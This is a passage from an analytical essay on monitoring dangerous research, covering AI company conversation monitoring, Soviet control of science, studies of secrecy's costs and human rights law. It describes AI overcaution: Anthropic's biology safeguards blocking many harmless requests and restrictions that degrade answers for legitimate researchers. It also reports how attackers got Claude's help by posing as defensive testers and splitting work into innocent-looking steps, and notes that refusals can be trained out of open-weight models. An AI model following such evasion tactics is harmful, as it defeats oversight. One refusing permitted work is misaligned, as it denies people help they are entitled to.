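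Human checking works for abuse images because a trained reviewer can usually recognize one. If software flagged a conversation about a new training method, even specialists might not know whether the method was dangerous. Nearly all the flagged conversations would be harmless, many of them homework, fiction or warnings. For example, a search of physicists' mail for talk of chain reactions in early 1939 would have turned up Szilard's letters asking his colleagues to keep quiet.

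Tracing a message is less intrusive than searching for one. India requires large messaging services to be able to identify who first sent a particular message if a court or other authority orders it in a serious case. A similar rule could help find whoever leaked a weapon design. But investigators would have to know about the message first, and by then other people would have read it.

### What people tell a chatbot

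AI companies can search conversations more easily than messaging companies can, because their systems normally have to process a user's words in readable form to answer them. People also tell chatbots things they have told nobody else.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) tell users that the company monitors for violations, with privacy safeguards and review processes, and that violators may lose access. Anthropic has caught hackers as well as the users who wanted dangerous help with biology. It reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organizations. The attackers told Claude they were doing defensive tests and split the work into steps that each looked innocent. Anthropic closed the accounts, notified victims and worked with the authorities.

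A monitor that judged each request separately could easily miss an attack like that. To catch it, a company has to connect a user's requests over days or weeks, perhaps across several accounts. This makes the monitoring more accurate, but it also requires the company to keep a record of what each person has been thinking about.

OpenAI's rules on child abuse show how a flag can lead to a police report. ChatGPT interrupts the user with a warning, and the company removes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours. After repeated violations, it may close the account or report the user to the authorities. OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, a very small number for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown,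 so outsiders can't tell whether any of the cases involved biology or hacking. Rijo (2026) says in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company also gave no baseline, and expects regular reports from early 2027.

Anthropic has disclosed less about when it goes to the police. It reported two users' conversations within six weeks in late 2026 and has published no threshold for doing so, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). A biologist therefore can't look up what might get her reported. One of the two users had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive, and a direct threat is much easier to judge than a scientific question.

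Companies also act on suspicion by restricting their models' answers. OpenAI is limiting what ChatGPT will say about past mass attacks, whatever the user's reason for asking and even if the details are available elsewhere. When a user's recent chats contain warning signs, the model will also become more cautious with other information that could be misused. These restrictions let the company respond to a vague suspicion without calling the police, but they also mean worse answers for a historian of terrorism.

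Mistakes also get in the way of research, as Anthropic found when its biology safeguards blocked too many harmless requests. Its less restricted model helps scientists at approved biomedical organizations, but independent researchers may find it harder to qualify.

Monitoring by AI companies does not cover someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and runs it on a private computer. No company sees the conversation, and the user can often train the model further to remove its refusals. Monitoring therefore works best against people who are careless or who need a better model than any they can download. Everyone else who uses a monitored service also loses some privacy.

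### Can software search without exposing what it reads?

Several techniques could find dangerous material without strangers reading most people's messages. Client-side scanning can keep everything on the phone except the matches. An AI monitor can read a whole conversation and report only that it found something, much as Scher proposes for inspecting AI companies' code. But with client-side scanning, the phone's owner can't see the list of forbidden files, so she has to trust that nobody has added a political leaflet or an unwelcome scientific paper to it.

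Cryptography can remove the need for some of this trust. With homomorphic encryption, a computer can process data without decrypting it, though much more slowly than usual. Secure hardware can run a program on data that the machine's owner can't read, and can prove to outsiders which program it ran. Users then have to trust the chip's maker, but not the company that operates it. With either technique, people would still have to decide what the program should look for, who may change it and what happens to the people it flags, and someone would still have to read the flagged conversations.

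Companies can also study conversations in bulk. With Clio, a tool Anthropic described in 2024, an AI model summarizes conversations without identifying details, and software groups similar summaries together. The system discards groups that are too small, and analysts see descriptions of the rest. This is a good way to notice that thousands of people have started asking about the same poison. It would miss a single scientist with an idea nobody else has had, because the tool protects privacy by hiding unusual individuals.

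Another problem is that software that can recognize a particular dangerous idea has to contain some description of it, which a thief might be able to extract. Watching for images doesn't create this problem, because a list of hashes reveals little about the pictures behind it.

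## What did state control of inquiry do to Soviet science?

For about seventy years the Soviet state decided what its scientists could study, publish and read. Officials could open a letter or stop a paper without asking a judge, so the Soviet Union is the fullest test of what such control does to research. The results are hard to interpret because the same state also shot scientists, cut them off from foreign colleagues and, in favored fields, paid them well. Officials mostly used their control to protect military secrets and party doctrine, and seldom for safety.

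### How officials watched scientists

The Communist Party controlled science first through appointments. It kept lists of important posts, and nobody could run an institute or edit a major journal without a party committee's approval.

A Soviet chemist who wanted to publish a paper in the 1970s needed a commission at her institute to certify that it contained no secrets. A censor from Glavlit, an agency founded in 1922, then checked it against a list of forbidden subjects before publication. She needed further permission to send it to a foreign journal. If foreigners invited her to a conference, she needed a reference vouching for her political reliability, and many scientists never got one. The state also restricted what she could read. Her institute's First Department, a security office linked to the KGB, kept the classified documents and controlled who saw them. Foreign journals reached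 her late, sometimes with articles cut out, and libraries kept many foreign books in restricted collections.

Weapons scientists often lived in closed cities, which did not appear on public maps and which outsiders needed a pass to enter. The secret police also ran prison laboratories, where arrested engineers designed aircraft and weapons. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space program, survived a labor camp and then worked in one of these laboratories under another prisoner, the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev.

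### Lysenko and the geneticists

In the 1920s the Soviet Union was one of the best places in the world to study genetics. The plant breeder Nikolai Vavilov collected seeds in about 50 countries. When the British geneticist William Bateson visited in 1925, Vavilov's network had 400 research stations and around 20,000 workers, according to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*.

After Stalin forced the peasants onto collective farms, agriculture collapsed, and about six million people died in the famine of 1932–1933. Officials wanted better harvests at once, and a young agronomist named Trofim Lysenko promised them. He recommended vernalization, which meant chilling the seeds of winter crops so that farmers could sow them in spring (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*, 2019). Experienced breeders thought the method promising but advised testing it thoroughly.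 In 1931 the government ordered farms to use it without waiting for the tests. By 1935 it had proved too laborious, and it sometimes stopped seeds from germinating. Lysenko blamed these failures on enemies.

Lysenko taught that a change in a plant's surroundings could change its heredity, and he denied that genes existed. Geneticists said they could produce new crop varieties in four or five years, and Lysenko said he needed two or three.

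Lysenko had some scientific standing. Roll-Hansen (2013), a historian of the affair, points out that he had made small but genuine contributions to plant physiology, which foreign scientists respected. Vavilov praised that work and hoped experiments would discredit the rest. An official judging Lysenko in 1932 would therefore have found eminent scientists who spoke well of him.

During Stalin's purges of 1936–1938, the police shot 12 of the 52 full members of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences. Lysenko became its president in 1938. The police arrested Vavilov in August 1940, and a court sentenced him to death the following July. He starved to death in prison in January 1943, according to Memorial University's *History of Soviet Genetics*.

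Even then, biologists kept teaching genetics and criticizing Lysenko. *Lysenkoism in Biology*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, reports that the head of the party's own science section attacked him in a speech to officials in April 1948. But Lysenko had already written to Stalin for help, and Stalin had promised him the party's support.

The academy met in Moscow on 31 July 1948, with about 700 people present. Stalin had personally gone over Lysenko's speech. Of the 56 speakers, eight defended genetics. At the end, Lysenko revealed that the party's Central Committee had approved his report, so nobody could safely criticize it. Three of the eight recanted immediately and four later. Only Joseph Rapoport refused. The party expelled him, and it took him about ten years to get back into science.

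Universities dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, 66 of them professors. Borinskaya and colleagues quote an estimate that the purge affected several thousand people, including those who were demoted or lost leading positions. Officials also destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains. A geneticist may need years to breed a replacement strain.

### How much harm did Lysenko do?

Historians agree that Lysenko did great harm to biology. He kept Khrushchev's support after Stalin died, and genetics returned fully to Soviet education only after Khrushchev fell in 1964, eleven years after the discovery of DNA's structure. *Getting Started on Lysenkoism* (Young, 1978) reports that no genetics textbook appeared between 1938 and the early 1960s and that generations of medical students learned no genetics at all. Recovery was slow even after the laboratories reopened, because many of the people who should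 have trained the next generation had never been trained themselves.

The effect on farming is harder to establish. The famine of 1932–1933, for which Lysenko is sometimes blamed, came before he had much power and helped him rise. Young recounts that the American biologists Richard Lewontin and Richard Levins found no sign in the statistics that Lysenko had reduced wheat yields, though they estimated that one of his planting schemes wasted a billion rubles. All three men were Marxists who wanted to rescue Marxist science from its association with Lysenko. Borinskaya and colleagues, by contrast, think the break with international genetics was especially devastating and also damaged the food supply.

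Part of the explanation is that people did not always obey. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a former student of Vavilov, bred high-yielding wheat while telling the authorities that he followed Lysenko's methods. *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1* (deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, 2017) cites his success as evidence that the campaign against genetics was less thorough than historians used to think.

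Lysenko may have done harm even though wheat yields held steady, since they might have risen without him. American farmers were getting much bigger maize harvests from hybrid seed, which breeders had developed with the help of genetics. Lysenko opposed the method, and in the 1950s the Soviet Union bought hybrid seed from the United States.

### Why physicists fared better

In the years after the 1948 session, party ideologists looked for a single correct doctrine in one subject after another. They planned a similar meeting to condemn quantum mechanics and relativity. Borinskaya and colleagues write that only the military importance of nuclear research stopped the meeting. Designing an atomic bomb required the physics that the ideologists wanted to condemn.

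The bomb did not protect every physicist or every field of physics. The police had shot the young theorist Matvei Bronstein in 1938 and jailed Lev Landau for a year. Cosmology had no military use, and in 1947 Stalin's chief ideologist, Andrei Zhdanov, denounced followers of Einstein who thought the universe was finite and had a beginning.

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, went from disgrace to favor within a decade. Soviet journalists denounced it in the early 1950s as a reactionary American pseudoscience, although the armed forces were already building computers. Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, was won over by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener's book on the subject, which he read in the restricted library of a secret design bureau. In 1955, two years after Stalin's death, Kitov and the mathematicians Sergei Sobolev and Alexei Lyapunov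 defended cybernetics in the country's leading philosophy journal. By 1961 the party had endorsed cybernetics in its official program.

Sobolev could speak up because he had helped to build the bomb. *Sobolev of the Euler School* (2008) describes how he also defended genetics and mathematical economics. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including heads of the nuclear and space programs, signed a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's domination of biology. Within two years physics institutes were opening genetics laboratories. Because the government depended on these physicists, they had more freedom than biologists did, and they used some of it to protect the biologists.

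### Excellent mathematics in an unfree country

The Soviet Union excelled in some fields of science and technology despite state control of inquiry. It launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first person into space in 1961. Its physicists won Nobel Prizes in 1958, 1962, 1964 and 1978, and its mathematicians were among the best in the world. *The Universe, the Cold War, and Dialectical Materialism* (2012) notes that severe repression caused no general decline in Soviet science. The historian Alexei Kojevnikov calls this the "main paradox of Soviet science".

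Funding explains much of how Soviet science fared under state control. The state paid for a huge scientific workforce and concentrated its best people on the projects it wanted most. Loren Graham (2003), in *Science in the New Russia*, writes that institute directors controlled the budgets, without peer review or individual grants. This worked fairly well where the directors were talented, as they often were in mathematics and theoretical physics, but badly in biology for much of the Soviet period and in the social sciences throughout.

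Mathematics had other advantages. Slava Gerovitch's *Informal Social Institutions in Soviet Mathematics* describes two common explanations for the success of Soviet mathematics. One is that party ideology had little bearing on the subject, so able students who wanted to avoid politics chose it. The other is the "blackboard rule", that Soviet scientists did best in subjects that needed no equipment beyond chalk or a pencil.

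Gerovitch finds both plausible but insufficient. Mathematicians still needed teachers, colleagues and news of other people's work, and the state obstructed all of these. His *Parallel Worlds* (2013) lists obstacles including obsessive secrecy rules, scarce foreign literature and discrimination in university admissions. He argues that the subject thrived because mathematicians built their own institutions alongside the official ones. They ran study groups for schoolchildren, taught free courses for students the top universities had rejected, and found jobs in applied institutes for people who could not get academic posts.

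The best known of these institutions was Israel Gelfand's weekly seminar at Moscow University, which ran from 1943 to 1989. Anyone could take part, from high school students to famous professors, but guards barred outsiders from the building. *Creative Discomfort* (Gerovitch, 2016) describes how visitors flashed the wrong identity card, climbed the fence or ran past the guards and up to the 14th floor. Gelfand often arrived up to two hours late, and people from all over Moscow shared their latest results in the corridor while they waited.

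Gelfand too had worked on the hydrogen bomb, which gave him some influence. He used it to start a journal that published Jewish mathematicians and dissidents whom other journals turned away. In 1968 he and nearly 100 others signed a letter protesting the forced hospitalization of a dissident mathematician. The authorities barred the signers from foreign travel and put party loyalists in charge of the mathematics faculty, but the seminar became even more popular.

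Soviet mathematics therefore shows that a field can do well under heavy control if its members find ways around it. It is much weaker evidence of how a field would do under control its members couldn't evade. Gelfand's visitors got past the guards because the guards didn't care enough to chase them, and nobody was recording the conversations in the corridor.

Economists could not escape in this way, because their subject was the party's own business. Nikolai Kondratiev's institute, the center of early Soviet economics, closed in 1928, and the police later shot him. After the purges of the 1930s, economics "nearly disappeared as an academic discipline", according to *Soviet Mathematics and Economic Theory in the Past Century* (2024). In 1939 the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich invented linear programming, a method for making the best use of limited resources. A planned economy needed such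 a method, but it seemed to conflict with Marxist ideas about value, and his main book on it was not published until 1959, after Americans had rediscovered the method.

### Can anyone measure the effect?

Paper and citation counts do not establish how much state control harmed Soviet science. Other scientists cited Soviet papers far less, on average, than American ones. But many of those papers were in Russian, foreigners rarely met the people who wrote them, and secrecy kept some of the best work out of print. A low count could reflect poor work or good work that few people saw. Soviet work in some fields was highly cited despite these barriers. In 1978–79 Gelfand was the most cited mathematician in the world.

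Economists have used the collapse of communism as a natural experiment, comparing what happened before and after the controls disappeared. But the effect of the controls is hard to isolate because state funding, borders and prices changed at nearly the same time.

In *Book Translations as Idea Flows*, Abramitzky and Sin (2014) studied 800,000 book translations and compared changes in communist countries with changes elsewhere to account for worldwide trends. After the collapse of communism, translations from Western languages into the languages of communist countries rose fourfold and soon reached Western levels, while translations between communist countries' languages fell by two thirds. Translations of Western books recovered most strongly in the applied and social sciences, and more completely in Eastern Europe and the Baltic states than in the rest of the former Soviet Union.

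These results are good evidence that communist governments kept out books that people wanted to read, but they don't measure how many discoveries this prevented. A physicist who read English didn't need a translation, and some of the increase may have come from new private publishers rather than from the end of censorship.

Soviet and Western mathematicians collaborated little before 1992, the Harvard Gazette notes in *After the Cold War*, and the two groups had come to specialize in different subjects. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians then emigrated, about 30 per cent of them to the United States, according to NBER's summary of *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). In that study, George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared American mathematicians whose research overlapped heavily with Soviet work to those whose research did not.

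The Americans who faced the most competition published less. They were more likely to move to lower-ranked universities or stop publishing, and less likely to write an outstanding paper. The newcomers' work made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total amount of mathematics grew much.

The study is strong evidence that people trained under Soviet control could compete with Americans. But the emigrants were probably better than the average Soviet mathematician, and nobody can observe what they would have achieved in a freer country. The study is only weak evidence that isolation did no harm, because university jobs were limited and the Americans' losses may have hidden gains from the exchange of ideas.

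After the controls ended, poverty did enormous damage to Russian science. Russia's science budget fell roughly tenfold between 1991 and 1999, and thousands of the best scientists emigrated, Graham writes. Dezhina and Graham (2002) add that thousands of others left science. The American financier George Soros paid for emergency grants, most of them $500, to more than 28,000 scientists. Eligibility depended on a formula, so Ina Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, could compare scientists who just qualified with similar scientists who just missed out. The grants more than doubled the publications of scientists near the cutoff and led many to stay in research, with lasting effects.

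Ganguli's result means that a little money could make a large difference to scientists who were free but had almost none. It doesn't show that money matters more than freedom in general, because the scientists she studied had already had a Soviet education, and she did not compare them with anyone who still lived under censorship.

None of these studies isolates the effect of control. The closest thing to a controlled comparison may be between genetics and mathematics in Stalin's last years. Soviet geneticists and mathematicians had both been among the world's best, and they lived in the same poor, isolated country under the same secret police. The party forbade the central theory of genetics but not that of mathematics, and only genetics collapsed. The fields also differed in other ways, including how much equipment they needed and how useful they were to the army. Still, the comparison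 suggests that banning the ideas at the center of a field does much more harm than general surveillance and censorship around it.

### Biopreparat

Lysenko left Soviet biologists far behind in molecular biology, and some of them turned to the armed forces for help. In the early 1970s the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, persuaded Soviet leaders that the new genetics could produce better biological weapons. He seems to have wanted military funding partly to rebuild his field.

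The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, promising not to develop or stockpile such weapons. Within about two years it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organization that made vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat did make some, but its main work was researching biological weapons and preparing to produce them. By most estimates, it eventually employed more than 30,000 people.

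The Soviet state used the same system to watch scientists for unauthorized work and to hide this crime, which it had authorized. First Departments controlled the documents, and employees signed secrecy pledges. Officials gave projects cover stories, so many junior staff knew little beyond their own tasks. Secrecy also hindered the research, because scientists in one institute often could not learn from those in another.

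In 1979 anthrax leaked from an army laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB seized the hospital records. Two pathologists secretly kept tissue samples and notes, which they published after the Soviet Union collapsed. Foreign governments learned how large the biological weapons program was mainly from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to Paris in 1989.

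Soviet control differed from narrow safety rules in one important way. The party told biologists what to believe and punished them for disagreeing, whereas a funder who refuses to pay for mirror bacteria asks no one to deny a fact. Researchers in a democracy can also criticize the rule in public, challenge it in court or get a job elsewhere. In *Why dogma into science won't go*, a review of a book on the affair, Jon Turney concludes that planning science turns into policing thought only under "rather special conditions". Roll-Hansen suggests how those conditions develop. He thinks Stalin could make such a bad decision in 1948 because the state had spent decades judging theories by their short-term practical success, which had weakened scientists' independent judgment.

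The comparison holds better for a ban on an entire line of research. If governments enforced MIRI's draft treaty for twenty years, including its ban on teaching forbidden methods, and then decided it was a mistake, few people would be left who could teach the subject. The Soviet Union had this problem with genetics. The treaty's supporters would accept that risk, since they want the skills to disappear.

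It also holds for any system where a government monitors its own scientists on behalf of other countries. Such a government can punish an independent researcher while exempting its own laboratories. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to prevent this. MIRI's draft would have inspectors, but given the American and Chinese vetoes, they would depend heavily on defectors like Pasechnik. A government that controls its scientists' travel can make it very hard for them to defect.

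## How much do secrecy and surveillance slow science in open societies?

Governments in open societies rarely control research as tightly as the Soviet Union did, and their milder restrictions are easier to study. Economists usually compare changes in the work of affected people with changes in the work of similar, unaffected people over the same years. This method can miss losses that fall on both groups.

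### Eleven thousand secret patents

During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered more than 11,000 applications kept secret, about one for every 25 filed, far above the recent rate. The orders covered 45 per cent of cryptography patents and 38 per cent of radar patents. Officials cancelled nearly all the orders at once in November 1945, so some inventions had been secret for five years and others for only a few months.

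Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used these differences to measure how secrecy affected later patenting. He estimates that a company whose wartime applications in a field all became secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s, and still about 25 points less likely in the late 1950s. The effect was much stronger for small companies. Gross found no clear effect on companies that did war research for the government, which could sell the government inventions they couldn't sell to anyone else.

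Secrecy also held back inventors who might have built on the hidden work. Outside the government's contractors, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited later than secret patents filed in 1940, which had stayed hidden for longer. The gap appeared in inventions from three or four years later and then faded. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-up work was lost, but inventors did not permanently forget the ideas. Du Pont's product catalogs fit this account. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the difference between these terms and those from other patents had disappeared.

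The secrecy orders seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. New technical words from secret patents became much more common in books only after 1945. We can't infer from this what German or Japanese spies knew.

Gross counts patents rather than inventions, and a company that stopped patenting may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets. He thinks this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because large companies would then have reacted more than small ones. He can't say how much invention the country lost overall. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

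### Cut off from foreign research

The First World War cut scientists off from foreign research and colleagues. Foreign journals arrived very late, and organizers cancelled international conferences or invited scientists from only one side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its former allies. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) traced the effects through 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930.

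After 1914, the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85 per cent relative to research from home. Citations to the enemy's pre-war research did not fall in the same way. If scientists had been refusing to cite the enemy out of patriotism, they should have cited both less, so they probably hadn't seen the new work.

American biochemists had relied on the best foreign research, while biologists had relied more on work done at home. Compared with the biologists, the biochemists published about 30 per cent fewer papers a year after 1914. Scientists who had relied on foreign work also produced less research that earned a Nobel Prize nomination. Losing access to the top 1 per cent of papers did at least twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3 per cent, and the most productive scientists lost the most. Withholding only a few important papers may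 therefore do little to limit the harm, since those may be the ones that other scientists most need.

Iaria and colleagues tested whether the war itself did the damage. They checked thousands of obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died at a higher rate. The results also held when they left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons, and when they allowed for shocks to each field in each camp. The 30 per cent figure is still a poor guide to the effect of most knowledge controls, because the war cut off nearly everything new from the other side for years.

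### Mice and anthrax

Restrictions can slow research even when nothing is secret. In the late 1990s, NIH agreements loosened intellectual-property restrictions on academics' use of certain genetically engineered mice. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared research that built on those mice with research that built on other engineered mice.

After the agreements made the mice easier to get, follow-up research on them rose significantly, mostly because scientists tried more varied lines of work. New researchers entered the field, and scientists did not create fewer new kinds of mice. Restricting access may therefore do much of its harm by keeping people from ever starting a project, and regulators can't count those people. But making a laboratory tool easier to get is different from releasing a secret idea, and the number of papers doesn't measure how useful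 they were.

Research on anthrax and Ebola offers a closer comparison for controls on dangerous science. The United States tightened its rules on who could hold such pathogens after the terrorist attacks of 2001. According to an analysis discussed in *Pathogen Security*, the field then grew, but each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in American research money as before. The rules don't explain all of the increase, since the government was also spending far more on the subject and new laboratories need time before they produce papers. But if compliance caused even part of it, counting papers alone would not have shown that cost.

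### Scientists under suspicion

From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against the theft of American technology and research. Also in 2018, NIH began asking universities about scientists who had not disclosed foreign support, most of it from China. By 2020 it had contacted 87 institutions about 189 scientists, at least 54 of whom reportedly lost their jobs, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank.

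*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China to 78,086 whose foreign co-authors came from elsewhere. After 2018 the first group's output fell by 2.1 per cent relative to the second's, and citations to its work fell by about 10 per cent. Disclosed cases involved only 214 scientists, and even if all of them had stopped publishing, that would probably account for less than a third of the drop in papers.

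The rest may be partly a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful inquiry or speech because they fear being watched or punished. Jia and Roberts's team interviewed 12 scientists, several of whom said they were less willing to start projects with colleagues in China. Others had lost funding or could no longer recruit Chinese students. KTVZ reports that many of the 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent surveyed at American universities had considered leaving the country or giving up on federal grants.

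These numbers are harder to trust because COVID-19 disrupted work with China soon after the investigations began. The gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic, but that leaves only one year of data unaffected by it. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that scientists in China now cite American research less often, so some of the fall in citations may not reflect worse research.

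Flynn and colleagues also found that ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8 to 11 per cent less productive and about 10 per cent more likely to leave. Ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to enter American doctoral programs. Formal policy changes could not explain all this, and Flynn and colleagues attribute it to perceived hostility. But a student who goes to Shanghai or London instead may do equally good work there, so the American loss is larger than the world's. China Daily (2024), a Chinese state newspaper, cites a 75 per cent rise in departures of China-born scientists after the initiative began, but adds that better funding and higher prestige in China attracted many of them.

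There is experimental evidence that suspicion affects how people judge research. *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration* describes two experiments that randomly varied the foreign partner in otherwise identical proposals. Among American policymakers, 68 per cent supported the project unconditionally when the partner was in Germany and 28 per cent when the partner was in China. Among scientists, the figures were 48 and 30 per cent. Many of the others wanted to attach conditions rather than reject the project. Random assignment rules out most other explanations for the gap, although withholding support in a survey is easier than turning down a real colleague.

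The pressure may also reduce collaboration most in fields it isn't aimed at. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, found that between 2018 and 2025 the share of papers by researchers in China that had foreign coauthors fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in fields with military uses, such as computer science and engineering, and by 8 to 24 points in fields such as nursing and psychology. She thinks scientists kept the partnerships they valued most and let the weaker ones go, but her data can't establish that. Much of the decline reflects the rapid growth of research done entirely within China, and her data don't capture partnerships that never formed.

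Wagner also suspects that authors have learned to use safer words. The term "jamming" became half as common in computer science papers from China but nearly five times as common worldwide. However, mentions of drones rose about sevenfold in the Chinese papers, much faster than elsewhere, which does not fit well with her explanation. If she is right, a program that screens abstracts for worrying terms would become less effective once scientists knew about it.

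### What people stopped looking up

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked about the agency's internet surveillance. The surveillance had been going on for years, so researchers could study what happened when people found out about it.

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) used Google data on 282 search terms in eleven countries, including some terms from a list that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Searches for terms that might look suspicious fell by about 5 per cent and recovered within months, according to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*. One news report said that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, which StatsChat's *Who’s afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called "a wild exaggeration" of a small but definite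 change. Priceonomics notes that people in other countries cut back on personally embarrassing searches, but Americans did not.

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney instead studied Wikipedia, which publishes more detailed traffic figures. He followed articles on 48 topics from the Homeland Security list, including Al Qaeda and "weapons grade", for 32 months. The Next Web (2016) reports that the articles drew between 2.2 million and 3 million views a month before the leaks and fewer than 2 million afterwards. The Intercept (2016) put the drop at 20 per cent, but Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) put it at nearly 30.

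Traffic may have fallen for reasons other than fear. An article posted on Strategic Study India (2016) suggests that the Snowden story pushed terrorism out of the news, so fewer people were curious about it. Penney found that traffic fell further for the topics people rated as most sensitive, which partly answers this objection. Lower curiosity alone wouldn't predict that difference, unless those topics also depended most on the news.

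Neither study measured the effect on research. A virologist has to keep reading about viruses even if being watched makes her nervous, but a mathematician who is just curious about them can stop, and nobody will know what he might have contributed. Both studies also came before people began confiding in AI assistants. The effect could be larger there, or smaller if people have become used to being watched.

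### Delays and losses

These estimates can't simply be added up or averaged. The secrecy orders Gross studied applied to particular inventions, and most of the damage he found was delay. Suspicion of links with China spread to tens of thousands of people whom nobody had accused. General monitoring of scientists' messages would reach even more people, and the Snowden studies offer only very indirect evidence about it. If a government watched everyone, researchers would have no unaffected group for comparison.

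When a discovery is delayed, people lose the benefits of having it sooner. GCHQ's secrecy about public-key cryptography, for example, deprived the world of its use for a few years. A discovery is lost only if nobody else makes it. Paper counts can't distinguish delayed discoveries from lost ones. The biochemists of 1920 published less, but someone else may have made the discoveries they missed in 1925.

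The difference between a fixed delay and a slower pace of research matters more the longer a control lasts. Suppose one policy makes every discovery three years late, while another permanently slows research by 10 per cent. After ten years, the second policy has put science only one year behind. After thirty years the two delays are equal, and after fifty the second has grown to five years and is still increasing.

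### How likely must the catastrophe be?

A rough calculation can compare the loss from slower research with the catastrophe that a control is meant to prevent. It rests on three simplifying assumptions, which are not estimates from the studies: research adds one percentage point a year to the growth of world output, the control slows research by a fixed fraction for fifty years, and losing a given share of output is equally bad whenever it happens.

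A 10 per cent slowdown then takes 0.1 percentage points off growth. Output is 0.1 per cent lower after one year and about 5 per cent lower after fifty. Over those fifty years, the losses add up to about 1.25 years of output.

A catastrophe that halved world output for ten years, close to Bostrom's threshold for devastation, would lose the world five years of output. The control would break even if it had a 25 per cent chance of preventing such a catastrophe at some point in the fifty years (1.25 divided by 5). If the catastrophe instead ended all output halfway through the period, the world would lose 25 years of output, and a 5 per cent chance would be enough.

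| Slowdown of all research | Chance needed if output halves for ten years | Chance needed if all output ends after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 0.25 per cent | 0.05 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 2.5 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 25 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 75 per cent | 15 per cent |

The first row could represent a narrow control that slows work by a tenth in fields that make up 1 per cent of research. The third row would require general monitoring that slowed every field by a tenth. No study has measured such a slowdown, and the true figure could be much smaller or larger.

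Different assumptions can change these thresholds greatly. If AI tripled what research adds to growth, a control would need three times the chance of success. Counting deaths as well as output would lower the thresholds for a catastrophe that killed many people, though slower medical research kills people too. Someone who cares about all future generations would accept a far smaller chance of preventing extinction. The calculation also leaves out lost liberty and the possibility that the slowed research would have produced a defense.

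The table gives the chance that the control *prevents* a catastrophe, which is lower than the chance that one would otherwise happen. If a control stops only one catastrophe in ten, the underlying risk has to be ten times the figure shown. For the narrow control and the ten-year catastrophe, the risk would have to be 2.5 per cent over fifty years. General monitoring that slowed all research by 10 per cent would fail the same test even if the catastrophe were certain.

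## Is freedom of thought a limit that no danger can override?

Under human rights law, no state may interfere with thought, however great the danger. This is an exception to weighing lost research against the chance of a catastrophe, which would justify any control that prevented enough harm. But most of what people propose to monitor is not thought in the legal sense, and states may restrict it if they have good enough reasons.

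### Three rights with different limits

Article 18 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. A state may suspend many other rights during an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but never this one. Lawyers call the protected inner sphere the *forum internum*. The Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 22* (1993) interprets the article as covering thoughts "on all matters" and allowing no limits on them.

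Freedom of expression has weaker protection than freedom of thought. Article 19 protects seeking, receiving and sharing ideas of all kinds, but a state may restrict this by law where necessary to protect other people's rights, national security, public order, health or morals. Article 17 forbids only "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy and correspondence, so police with a proper warrant may read someone's letters. In an emergency, a state can suspend both articles as far as the situation strictly requires.

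A second treaty, on economic, social and cultural rights, protects freedom of research. According to *The origin and contested meaning of freedom*, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which is in charge of that treaty, essentially ignored the provision until 2020. The committee's *General comment No. 25* (2020) then explained that the freedom is not absolute. A limit must have a basis in law, promote the general welfare in a democratic society and not do more harm than good. If several measures would work, the state must choose the least restrictive. A state has a strict burden of justification if it restricts the *content* of research rather than, for example, how scientists treat their human subjects.

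By that standard, refusing to fund research on mirror bacteria is easy to defend. MIRI's draft AI treaty would be much harder to defend because it bans teaching and publishing as well as research. Its supporters believe that limits on chips would not be enough on their own, but they would have to prove it.

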